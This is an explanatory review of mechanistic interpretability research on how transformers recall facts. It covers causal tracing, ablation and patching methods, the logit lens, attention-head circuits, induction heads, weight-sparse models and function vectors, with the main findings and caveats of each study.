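# Circuits and Factual Recall in Transformers: The Evidence Behind and Around Causal Tracing

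## Transformers, circuits and the question of where facts are recalled

Given the words "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the language model GPT-2 XL reliably continues with "Seattle". The model learned this fact from its training text and stores it somewhere in its 1.5 billion numerical parameters, which it uses in a fixed series of arithmetic steps each time it runs. Researchers who study factual recall in transformers try to find out which of those steps produce "Seattle".

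The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that examines a trained network's internals to work out what algorithm it carries out. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) liken this to reverse-engineering a compiled program, and hope it will help explain safety problems in large models and anticipate new ones. The Space Needle example comes from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a method that restores single internal states of a damaged run to find which ones carry the fact. Earlier and later studies used other methods, but nearly all rely on the same description of the transformer and a few shared tools for analyzing it.

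### From prompt to prediction

The transformer is the neural network design behind most large language models. GPT-2 XL is a decoder-only transformer, which processes text from left to right and predicts what comes next. It first splits the prompt into tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257 words and word fragments ("autoregressive" becomes "aut" and "oregressive"). For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of 1,600 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

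These vectors then pass through 48 layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and a layer never replaces it. The layer computes two outputs and adds them on. For token position i and layer l:

h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

Here a is the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP layer.

An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one. At the final token of the prompt, "of", a head assigns a weight to every position up to and including "of", with the weights summing to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the residual stream at "of". Separate matrices determine where the head attends (its QK circuit) and what it writes from there (its OV circuit). Textbook descriptions concatenate the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiply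 them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result, so each head can be treated as adding its own output to the residual stream.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It expands the vector, typically to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and shrinks the result back to the original size. In the notation of Meng and colleagues, where γ is a normalisation step and σ the non-linear function:

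m_i(l) = W_proj σ( W_fc γ( a_i(l) + h_i(l−1) ) )

This design alone has two consequences for factual recall. First, only attention heads move information between positions, and the model computes its prediction from the last position. Anything it computes about the Space Needle at the position of the name can therefore affect the answer only if attention heads carry it to "of". Second, heads cannot use information from later positions. The last token of the name is the first position where the model has the full name, but it has not yet processed "is located in the city of", so nothing it computes there can depend on whether the rest of the sentence is about the city, the architect or the height.

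After the last layer, the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which gives one score, or logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and rescales them into probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole step as:

y = softmax( LN(h(L)) W_U )

LN is the layer normalisation and L is the number of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Many experiments therefore measure a difference, such as the logit of "Seattle" minus that of "Paris".

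### From a sum to a graph

Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum. For GPT-2 XL it has 97 terms: the embedding, 48 attention outputs and 48 MLP outputs. Multiplication by W_U distributes over a sum, so the logit of "Seattle" also splits into 97 shares, and the attention shares split again by head. Ferrando and colleagues call this direct logit attribution. However, the normalisation divides by the spread of the whole vector, so each share depends a little on all the others. The usual remedy is to treat that divisor as a constant.

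The same holds for what goes into each component. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of the i-th component as a function of everything before it:

y_i = f_i( y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1) )

with y_0 for the embedding. Each earlier output enters as a separate term. In a network where every layer overwrote the last, layer 3 could influence layer 30 only through the 26 layers in between. In a transformer, the output of layer 3 is still there as a term in the input of layer 30, unless some layer has written its negative in the meantime. A researcher can swap that one term and leave the others alone. This is what justifies drawing the model as a graph, with components as nodes and an edge from j to i wherever the output of j is a term in the input of i. Since no edge runs backwards, the graph has no loops.

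Researchers have to choose what counts as a node, because the arithmetic does not determine it. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) treat this as a choice made at the outset. The nodes can be heads and MLP layers for a coarse picture, or single neurons, or there can be a separate node for each token position. The choice greatly changes the size of the problem. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers in the models they studied, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. Conmy and colleagues worked with about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, while Bhaskar and colleagues reported 3.88 million for CodeLlama-13B.

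A circuit is a subgraph of this graph that, according to the researchers who propose it, produces a given behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) traces the term to a 2020 definition by Chris Olah and colleagues, in which the nodes were features, meaning properties of the input that the network represents. Work on transformers has mostly moved to using heads and MLP layers as nodes, but the right unit is still an open question. The choice matters because a circuit of whole MLP layers and a circuit of single neurons can both describe the same model correctly and yet support quite different conclusions about it.

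Meng and colleagues write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model recalls the fact if it predicts the object. Many prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", can express the same triple, so a mechanism that responds to only one of them is tied more to its wording than to the fact.

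### Removing a component, reading a vector

To claim that a circuit produces "Seattle", a researcher has to show that the model still gives that answer when the rest of the model contributes nothing useful. This requires ablation, which replaces a component's output with something uninformative. The three common replacements remove different things.

Zero ablation replaces an activation with a vector of zeros. It is the simplest method to carry out but the hardest to defend, because zero has no special meaning inside the model. If a head adds the same offset on every prompt and later layers rely on it, zeroing the head breaks the output for reasons unrelated to recalling Seattle.

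Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average output over a set of prompts. Resampled ablation replaces it with the component's output on one other prompt, and is usually repeated over many prompts. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that both methods delete only the information that varies across the chosen prompts. If all the prompts are English sentences about landmarks, the replacement still carries the information that the text is in English and about a landmark, but not which landmark it was.

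*The Hydra Effect* (2023) explains that mean ablation and resampled ablation can give different results in a non-linear network, because the first inserts an average activation and the second averages the effects of many separate insertions. Researchers also disagree about whether mean ablation keeps the model near its usual range of activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* groups it with resampling as a method that does. Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling and cite the objection that an average, like a zero, can lie far from any state the model could reach.

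The results of resampling depend heavily on which other prompt supplies the states. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Inserting states from "The Louvre is in" picks out components that process the landmark. Inserting states from an Italian version of the sentence picks out components that track the language, and may leave recall of the fact unaffected. Contrasting "in the city of" with "in the country of" isolates the components that select the attribute.

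The general procedure is called activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies an internal state from one run into the other. The change in the output measures how much that state matters to the difference between the prompts.

The remaining tool leaves the computation alone. The final step of the model turns a 1,600-number vector into scores over the vocabulary, and nothing prevents a researcher from applying it early, to the vector after layer 12 or layer 33:

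p(l) = softmax( LN(h(l)) W_U )

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced this projection onto the vocabulary in *interpreting GPT* (2020) and called it the logit lens. It gives the prediction the model would make "assuming nothing more is added to the residual stream" (*What do your logits know?*, 2026). The projection works because layers add small changes to a shared vector and so tend to keep the same coordinates. nostalgebraist imagines a model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its vectors at every layer. The model would contain the same information, but the lens would return gibberish. Failure to read "Seattle" from a vector is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

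*MicroLens* (2026) describes two later variants that try to correct for drifting coordinates. The tuned lens learns a separate linear map and offset for each layer. The J-lens uses the top layer's average sensitivity to changes in the layer under study, estimated once on web text.

### Four claims about a place in the model

"The model recalls this fact in its middle layers" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement about causal tracing comes from switching between these meanings.

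The weakest reading is that the information is present at a place. For example, a researcher might train a small classifier, called a probe, to identify a landmark's city from the vector at the last token of its name. If the probe succeeds, the vectors correlate with the cities. Ferrando and colleagues stress that this correlation is no evidence that the model uses the information for its own prediction, and a sufficiently flexible probe may have learned the task by itself. A vocabulary projection with "Seattle" at the top is also no evidence that the model uses the information.

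Whether the model uses the information is a causal question, so answering it requires an intervention. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish a passive correlate from a state that drives the output. Restoring an intact state in a damaged run tests whether that state is sufficient to recover the answer, while damaging it in an intact run tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a simple case to show that neither implies the other. If either of two heads can supply "Seattle" alone, restoring one of them recovers the answer, but damaging one leaves the answer unchanged.

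A stored fact must be in the model's weights, because the association between the Space Needle and Seattle persists between runs, while an internal state exists only while the model processes a prompt. If restoring the state after layer 20 brings back "Seattle", that state may only be carrying along something that the weights of layer 10 produced, since it was computed from the intact output of all the layers below. A fact also may not have a single location, since many layers could each contribute a part. Meng and colleagues therefore treat the two questions separately and follow their experiments on activations with experiments on weights.

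Where best to change the fact is a separate, practical question. An editor who wants the model to answer "Paris" will look for a change that holds up under rephrasing and leaves the locations of other landmarks alone. A change later in the computation could override the stored fact without altering it, so an edit that succeeds at some layer does not prove that the fact was stored there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that much work on model editing has been motivated by the assumption, which seems natural, that the place to edit a fact is where it is stored.

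Some kinds of evidence bear on these claims more than others. Researchers can analyse weights without running any text through the model, which shows what a component can do. Training curves show when a component and an ability appear, and whether they appear together. The texts that most strongly activate a neuron show what it responds to. Interventions on activations test what the model uses. Researchers can also intervene on weights to test whether a change in one place changes the fact the model recalls. Automated search applies interventions, or fast estimates of their effects, to thousands or millions of edges at once.

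## Reading mechanisms from the weights of small attention-only models

A transformer's weights determine its output for every possible prompt. In principle, a researcher could therefore work out how a model operates by multiplying its weight matrices together and inspecting the products, without giving it any text. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues tried this on transformers with zero, one and two layers. They trained these models without MLP layers, leaving only attention heads between the embedding and the unembedding. A typical model had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers, about half the width of GPT-2 XL's.

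### Where a head attends and what it writes

An attention head has four weight matrices. Three of them convert the residual stream vector x at a position into shorter vectors, here of 64 numbers each: a query (W_Q x), a key (W_K x) and a value (W_V x). The dot product of the query at position i and the key at position j gives a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights. The head multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. The fourth matrix, W_O, converts the sum back to the residual stream's length, 768 numbers.

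Elhage and colleagues point out that these matrices only ever act in pairs. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score and the head's output are:

score(i, j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

A(i, j) is the attention weight from i to j. The description replaces queries, keys and values with one matrix for the QK circuit and one for the OV circuit.

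They can be studied separately because, apart from the normalisation steps, the only non-linear part of an attention-only model is the computation of where to attend. If we run the model once to record all the attention weights, then run it again with those weights fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

### Zero layers and one layer

A zero-layer model embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. If the token is represented by a one-hot vector t, the logits are W_U W_E t, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the unembedding matrix. The model cannot move information between positions, so it predicts the next token from the current one alone. At best, it can approximate how often each token follows any given token in the training text.

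The product W_U W_E also appears in every larger transformer, because the residual stream carries the embedding directly to the end. Elhage and colleagues found that the product often encodes pairs that general grammatical rules do not cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Adding a layer of heads turns the model into a product of three factors: the unembedding, the attention layer (which passes the stream on and adds the heads' outputs), and the embedding. Multiplying out the product gives a sum:

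logits(i) = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) W_U W_OV,h W_E t_j

This is the path expansion, in which each term corresponds to one complete route from an input token to the output. The direct path contributes the token-pair statistics, and each head h contributes one term. The attention scores expand in the same way, to t_iᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK,h W_E t_j.

Each head now has two matrices with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the expanded QK matrix gives the attention score from a current token B to an earlier token A. An entry in the expanded OV matrix gives how much attending to A raises the logit of a possible next token C. Together, the matrices describe patterns of the form "A ... B C", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In one of their examples, A is "Israel", B is "K" and C is "nes". The head at "K" attends back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes",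 which continues the name of the Israeli parliament, the Knesset. This small piece of factual knowledge is stored in the weights of an attention head.

Most of what the one-layer models learned was cruder. Their heads used much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. To measure this, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of the expanded OV matrix. A positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted combination of tokens that raises its own logits, and a random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads were copying heads. The researchers warn that the statistic is imperfect, since a head whose matrix has only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logits of some tokens it attends to.

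The separation into QK and OV also forces certain errors. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay". Its QK matrix must give "keep" a high attention score when the current token is "in" or "at", and its OV matrix must raise both "mind" and "bay" whenever the head attends to "keep". The OV matrix has no access to the current token, so the head also raises "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently. They had used the weights to predict behaviour that looks senseless from the outputs alone, but they did not measure how much it reduced the models' accuracy.

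A one-layer model could store the Space Needle's location the same way, with a head that attends from "of" to "Needle" and raises the logit for "Seattle". But the query at "of" depends only on that word and its position, so the head would raise the logit for "Seattle" after both "The Space Needle is located in the city of" and "The Space Needle is a symbol of".

A table of skip-trigrams also does not fully describe the model's predictions. Attention weights sum to one, so the weight on "keep" depends on the scores of every other token in the context. A token with a high entry in the QK matrix can still receive little attention if another token scores higher.

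### How heads in two layers combine

In a two-layer model, second-layer heads read from the residual stream after first-layer heads have written to it. How much a later component reads of an earlier one's output depends on the product of the earlier one's output matrix and the later one's input matrix. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights, and they exist between any two layers, however far apart. Each head reads and writes through just 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions, so the virtual weights between two heads can easily be near zero, in which case the later head reads almost nothing the earlier one wrote.

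Write e for the embedding at a position and a for what the first-layer heads added there. The score in a second-layer head then expands into four terms:

score(i, j) = e_iᵀ W_QK e_j + a_iᵀ W_QK e_j + e_iᵀ W_QK a_j + a_iᵀ W_QK a_j

A one-layer model has only the term with two embeddings. Where a_i appears on the left, an earlier head has influenced the query. This is called query composition. Where a_j appears on the right, an earlier head has influenced the key, which is called key composition. The last term involves both. The terms containing a_i or a_j let the attention pattern depend on context as well as on the two tokens being compared.

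Value composition, by contrast, leaves the second head's attention pattern unchanged. If a first-layer head moves information from position 3 to position 7, and a second-layer head moves it from 7 to 12, the pair acts like one head that attends from 12 to 3. Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual attention head. Its attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, and its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of layers, so deep models can have a great many.

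"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" had to run its two-layer model on text to check whether virtual heads, which are paths through two heads, mattered. The first run recorded the attention patterns, which were kept fixed from then on. The second run saved each head's output but withheld it from the residual stream, so that only the direct path reached the end. The third run inserted the saved outputs, which allowed paths through one head, and repeating this step allowed paths through two. The drop in loss (prediction error) at each step measured the contribution of paths of that length. Paths through two heads added little, and most of the benefit from single heads came from the second layer.

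### Building an induction head

The second layer was useful mainly because of key composition, which formed induction heads. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it, so given A B C A, it predicts B.

A one-layer model cannot do this, because the key at each position depends only on the token there and its position. To continue the pattern, the final A should attend to B in the sequence A B C A and to C in A C B A. But in a one-layer model, the key for B contains no information about which token came before it. A head could learn to favour a fixed distance, but the distance back to the earlier occurrence changes from text to text. At best, a one-layer model can learn special cases. For example, if a tokenizer has one token for " Ralph" with a leading space but splits "Ralph" into "R" and "alph" without it, a head can learn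 to attend from "R" to " Ralph" and predict "alph".

With two layers, a first-layer head attends from every position to the one before it and copies across which token it found. At B it writes "preceded by A" into the residual stream, in dimensions that leave B's own embedding readable. The second-layer head builds its keys from these marks and its queries from the current token. With an illustrative score of 5 for a match and 0 otherwise, the final A gives:

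| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Mark from the first-layer head | none | preceded by A | preceded by B | preceded by C |
| Score from the final A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.7% | 98% | 0.7% | 0.7% |

In the softmax, e⁵ is about 148 and e⁰ is 1, so position 2 receives 148/151 of the attention, or 98%. The head's OV matrix then reads B's own embedding at that position and raises the logit of B. (The models of Elhage and colleagues also had a special start token before the text. Induction heads attend to it when the current token has not occurred before, and then write almost nothing.)

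In the expansion above, this is the key-composition term. The mark at B is the first-layer head's OV matrix applied to the embedding of A, so the score becomes e_Aᵀ W_QK W_OV e_A. The mechanism works if W_QK W_OV gives a high score to any token paired with itself and the second-layer head's own OV matrix copies. Both properties should show up as positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues plotted the heads by these two measures, and all the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are positive. They had first picked out these heads for strong key composition, which raises a worry about circularity, but strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues. The heads also found the right position in sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics don't help.

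One part of the analysis later needed correcting. The original diagram showed key composition with a single first-layer head as the only significant composition in the model. It was based on a measure of the size of matrix products such as W_QK W_OV, which the researchers used to summarise matrices too large to inspect. Because of a bug, the group's own software computed a different quantity, one that happens to respond strongly to induction heads. The corrected version still shows the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The bug did not affect the algebra.

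### What the algebra leaves out

Elhage and colleagues simplified their models by leaving out biases, layer normalisation and MLP layers. Omitting biases (constants that a layer adds) loses no generality, because an equivalent model can represent them with an extra dimension that always equals one. Most of layer normalisation can also merge into neighbouring weights, but the division by the spread of the vector cannot. It changes with the input and so rescales every path through that layer by a varying amount, which makes paths through different layers hard to compare. The missing MLP layers are by far the largest gap, since they hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer and their non-linear function prevents the expansion into paths.

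For the simplified model, the path expansion is an identity, so it holds for every input and doesn't require sampling prompts or choosing a replacement for an ablated component. But with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single expanded OV matrix has 2.5 billion entries, and someone has to decide which ones to look at and what pattern they form. Individual entries can also mislead, because scores from different current tokens are not on a common scale, and a weight near zero may only mean that another head already does the job. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of a one-layer model to understanding a giant linear regression or a large database, where the procedure is fully understood but there is too much content for anyone to hold in their head.

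### Reading heads in full-size models

Elhage and colleagues reported that large models also form many induction heads, built on the same key composition. Later researchers have tried to read other heads from their weights. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, computed the expanded OV matrix for heads in six models, the largest of them Llama-3.1 70B. They decided in advance what to look for, which removed some of the human judgement. For a relation such as country to capital, they took a list of pairs and counted how often the capital was among the 10 highest entries in the country's row (25 for the Llama models, whose vocabulary is larger). They counted a head as implementing the relation if this was true for at least 15% of the pairs.

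Scores computed from the weights might not match what a head does when the model runs, because a head in layer 20 receives the embedding of "France" only after 19 layers of heads and MLPs have added to it. Elhelo and Geva therefore ran Llama-3.1 8B on prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked what each head promoted. Across heads, the scores from the weights and from the runs correlated at 0.85 for matching countries to capitals. The correlation was only about 0.45 for matching works to locations, and similar for products and companies.

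They also zeroed the outputs of the heads with the highest scores for a relation. This reduced accuracy at naming capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Accuracy on control tasks did not drop. The comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that the fall was due to unrelated damage, which zero ablation can cause. At least for capitals, then, the association can be read from the weights of some heads, and the model needs those heads to answer.

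The method leaves out the QK matrix, so it doesn't show when the head attends to the country. It also handles only words that form a single token, which excludes most names, including the Space Needle. Elhelo and Geva then dropped the fixed list of relations and had GPT-4o describe each head's most prominent entries, which produced descriptions for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B.

### Training models whose weights are easier to read

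Another approach changes the model instead of the reading method. In ordinary dense models, where nearly all weights are non-zero, a single neuron often takes part in many unrelated computations. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features must share neurons. For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained non-zero. Unlike the 2021 models, these included MLP layers.

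For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. A node is a small unit, such as one neuron or one dimension of a key, and an edge is a single non-zero weight. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same training loss.

The circuit that closes a Python string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early MLP layer computes one signal that is positive at any opening quotation mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal as its key, so it attends to the opening mark, and the second as its value, so it copies the type of mark.

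Gao and colleagues ran a stronger test on a circuit for closing nested lists. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a bracket signal over the whole context, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with one bracket too few. The full sparse model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability.

However, the search for these circuits used task data as well as the weights. Gao and colleagues think the string circuit could have been found without task data, since its four main components have only 41 edges. The list circuit's six main channels have 283 edges, and components left out of their account add another 1,217, which they consider too many to trace unaided. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability.

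The search can go wrong by finding a circuit for an absurd task. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on short English stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then searched for a circuit that, after a clause about a named person, predicts "is" if the name is male and "when" if it is female. The search found one with over 95% accuracy and only about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of predicting "he" or "she".

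In another experiment, the model had to pick the pronoun matching the first of two names, and the search used only prompts where the names differed in gender. A circuit that uses the second name and outputs the opposite gender does equally well on those prompts. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts. Many of the resulting circuits got nearly every same-gender prompt wrong, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on those prompts. Drori replaced deleted nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, and he thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. He concludes that the search procedure is flawed and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

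In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without first choosing a task. They set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where in a body of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered at most 25%.

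In repeated tests on new text, rules held up for 15% of the sampled non-zero weights in the model of Gao and colleagues and 9.6% in a sparse model of Drori's, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Sparse training helps, but most weights that remain non-zero still have no reliable description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and most of them test for a single token.

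Sparse training does not help interpret existing dense models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead split the weight matrices of a trained dense model into a sum of simple pieces, each the product of one column vector and one row vector. They optimised the pieces so that only a few are needed on any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination. They enforced this with an adversary that picks the most damaging removals. This requirement targets the kind of failure Drori found. A parameter decomposition researcher explained in a comment on Drori's post that a search free to delete any nodes can pick ones whose effects cancel out to give the right answer.

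Bushnaq and colleagues' results cast doubt on treating the head as the basic unit. The pieces they found in attention layers typically spanned several heads. Even attending to the previous token, which Elhage and colleagues had traced to a single head, involved several heads working together. Bushnaq and colleagues studied pairs of query pieces and key pieces instead of one QK matrix per head. One such pair detects "it" together with a verb such as "is". The model they took apart had four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of GPT-2 XL.

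## Induction heads and in-context learning: training curves and ablations

Suppose an article mentions "the Space Needle in Seattle" and later repeats "the Space Needle in". A model can predict "Seattle" without recalling the fact from its weights, because an induction head can find the earlier phrase and copy the word that followed. Using the text of the prompt to make better predictions is called in-context learning.

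Elhage and colleagues had traced induction heads through the weights of two-layer models, but they had no way to do the same for large models with MLP layers. Many of the same researchers at Anthropic therefore gathered indirect evidence by observing models during training, altering their architecture and removing heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size.

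### Scoring heads and measuring in-context learning

Their 34 models included small ones with one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without, and six full-scale models from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training, but only 14 or 15 of each full-scale model.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defines induction heads by behaviour, as heads that score well on both prefix matching and copying. The prefix-matching score is measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. It is the share of a head's attention that goes, at each token, to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of that token. The copying score measures whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. It runs from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens in the sequence, to 1, if it raises only the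 attended token's logit. In the small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with measures computed from the weights.

To measure in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues compared the model's loss at two positions in the text:

score = loss(500th token) − loss(50th token)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Tokens are easier to predict with more context, so the score is negative, and a larger gap between the losses at positions 50 and 500 means more in-context learning. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50 (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5).

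### A sudden change early in training

In every model with more than one layer, the gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there for the rest of training. This happened within the first few billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for large models. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss showed a visible bump. The one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, showed none of these changes.

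The models' predictions also changed as induction heads would change them. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got much better at completing "Durs" with "leys" when the name had appeared earlier. It got worse at predicting "Potter" at the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

This evidence covers the full range of model sizes, but it is correlational. More than 75% of the final in-context learning appeared in this window, but it may not all be due to induction heads. The model may have learned something more general at that point, such as how to combine heads in different layers, which would produce induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time. The coincidence in timing is also weaker evidence in the full-scale models, where the researchers had at most 15 snapshots to compare.

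To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. Normally an earlier head has to copy information about each token to the next position. In the "smeared key" models, each head could instead mix the key at position j with the key before it:

k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

The model learns α for each head, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. With smeared keys, a one-layer model showed the sudden improvement, and a two-layer model showed it earlier than an unmodified two-layer model. This is good evidence that the improvement depends on what induction heads need. But the researchers tried smeared keys only in models with one or two layers, and larger models can contain mechanisms that small ones lack.

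### Removing the heads

The most direct evidence came from ablations, in which Olsson and colleagues set the output of one head at a time to zero while keeping later heads' attention patterns fixed from the intact run. They did this more than 50,000 times across models and snapshots. In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLP layers, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism, because zeroing a head can also disrupt later MLP layers.

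The full-scale models were not ablated, because a complete set of ablations would have required too much compute. The claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, therefore rested on training curves and analogy with small models.

Olsson and colleagues also described individual heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 followed a sentence through its French and German translations, attending to the word that should come next. Another helped to label lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the right category. These examples suggest that induction can work on similar meanings as well as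 identical tokens, but they are hand-picked and don't show how much of the model's in-context learning works this way.

In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a more specific test in two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced a head's attention scores with those of an idealised version. For the head that attends to the previous token, this recovered 99% of the loss that ablating the head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule recovered about 65%, and matching on two preceding tokens recovered another 10%. The textbook description of an induction head therefore captures most, but not all, of what the head contributes.

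Removing one head at a time can also hide a mechanism that several heads share. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, studied a small model in which many second-layer heads became induction heads. Accuracy was around 98% when they removed only the strongest one, and also when they removed all the others instead.

### Few-shot learning and function vectors

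Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →", and the model has to work out the task and answer "dirty". Olsson and colleagues used the term more broadly. They measured in-context learning by the loss at different positions because this covers everything a model picks up from context and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks.

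One of their own results shows how much the two meanings differ. After the sudden change, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about the same in a two-layer model as in the 13-billion-parameter one. The large model was better at every position, but gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens. A measure that gives these two models similar scores probably doesn't track how well they perform tasks from examples.

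A second explanation of few-shot learning appeared soon afterwards, when Todd et al. and Hendel et al. independently found that models form function vectors, which are compact representations of the task that the examples demonstrate. Researchers can extract a function vector from the outputs of certain attention heads, called function vector heads. Adding the vector to the residual stream on a prompt without useful examples can make the model perform the task.

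Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models (including GPT-2 XL) and Llama 2 7B. Their induction score is close to the prefix-matching score. They repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed the same token in the first copy, then averaged the results over 1,000 sequences.

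The function vector score uses activation patching. For the antonym task, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on many prompts with correct antonym pairs and average the head's output. Call this average ā.
2. Shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrate the task ("hot → small, big → cold, clean →").
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the head's output with ā, and measure how much the probability of "dirty" rises.

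In symbols, where p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y the correct answer and f(p̃)[y] the probability the model gives to y:

S_FV(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Yin and Steinhardt averaged this over many tasks, with ten examples per prompt. They also tested the vectors by adding up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads for a task and inserting the sum a third of the way through the model. In most models, though not in Pythia 2.8B, this recovered most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers.

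### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score were mostly different heads. The two sets had no overlap in seven of the 12 models and 5–15% overlap in the other five. The scores were still correlated. In most models, a typical function vector head had a higher induction score than 90–95% of all heads, and induction heads also had high function vector scores.

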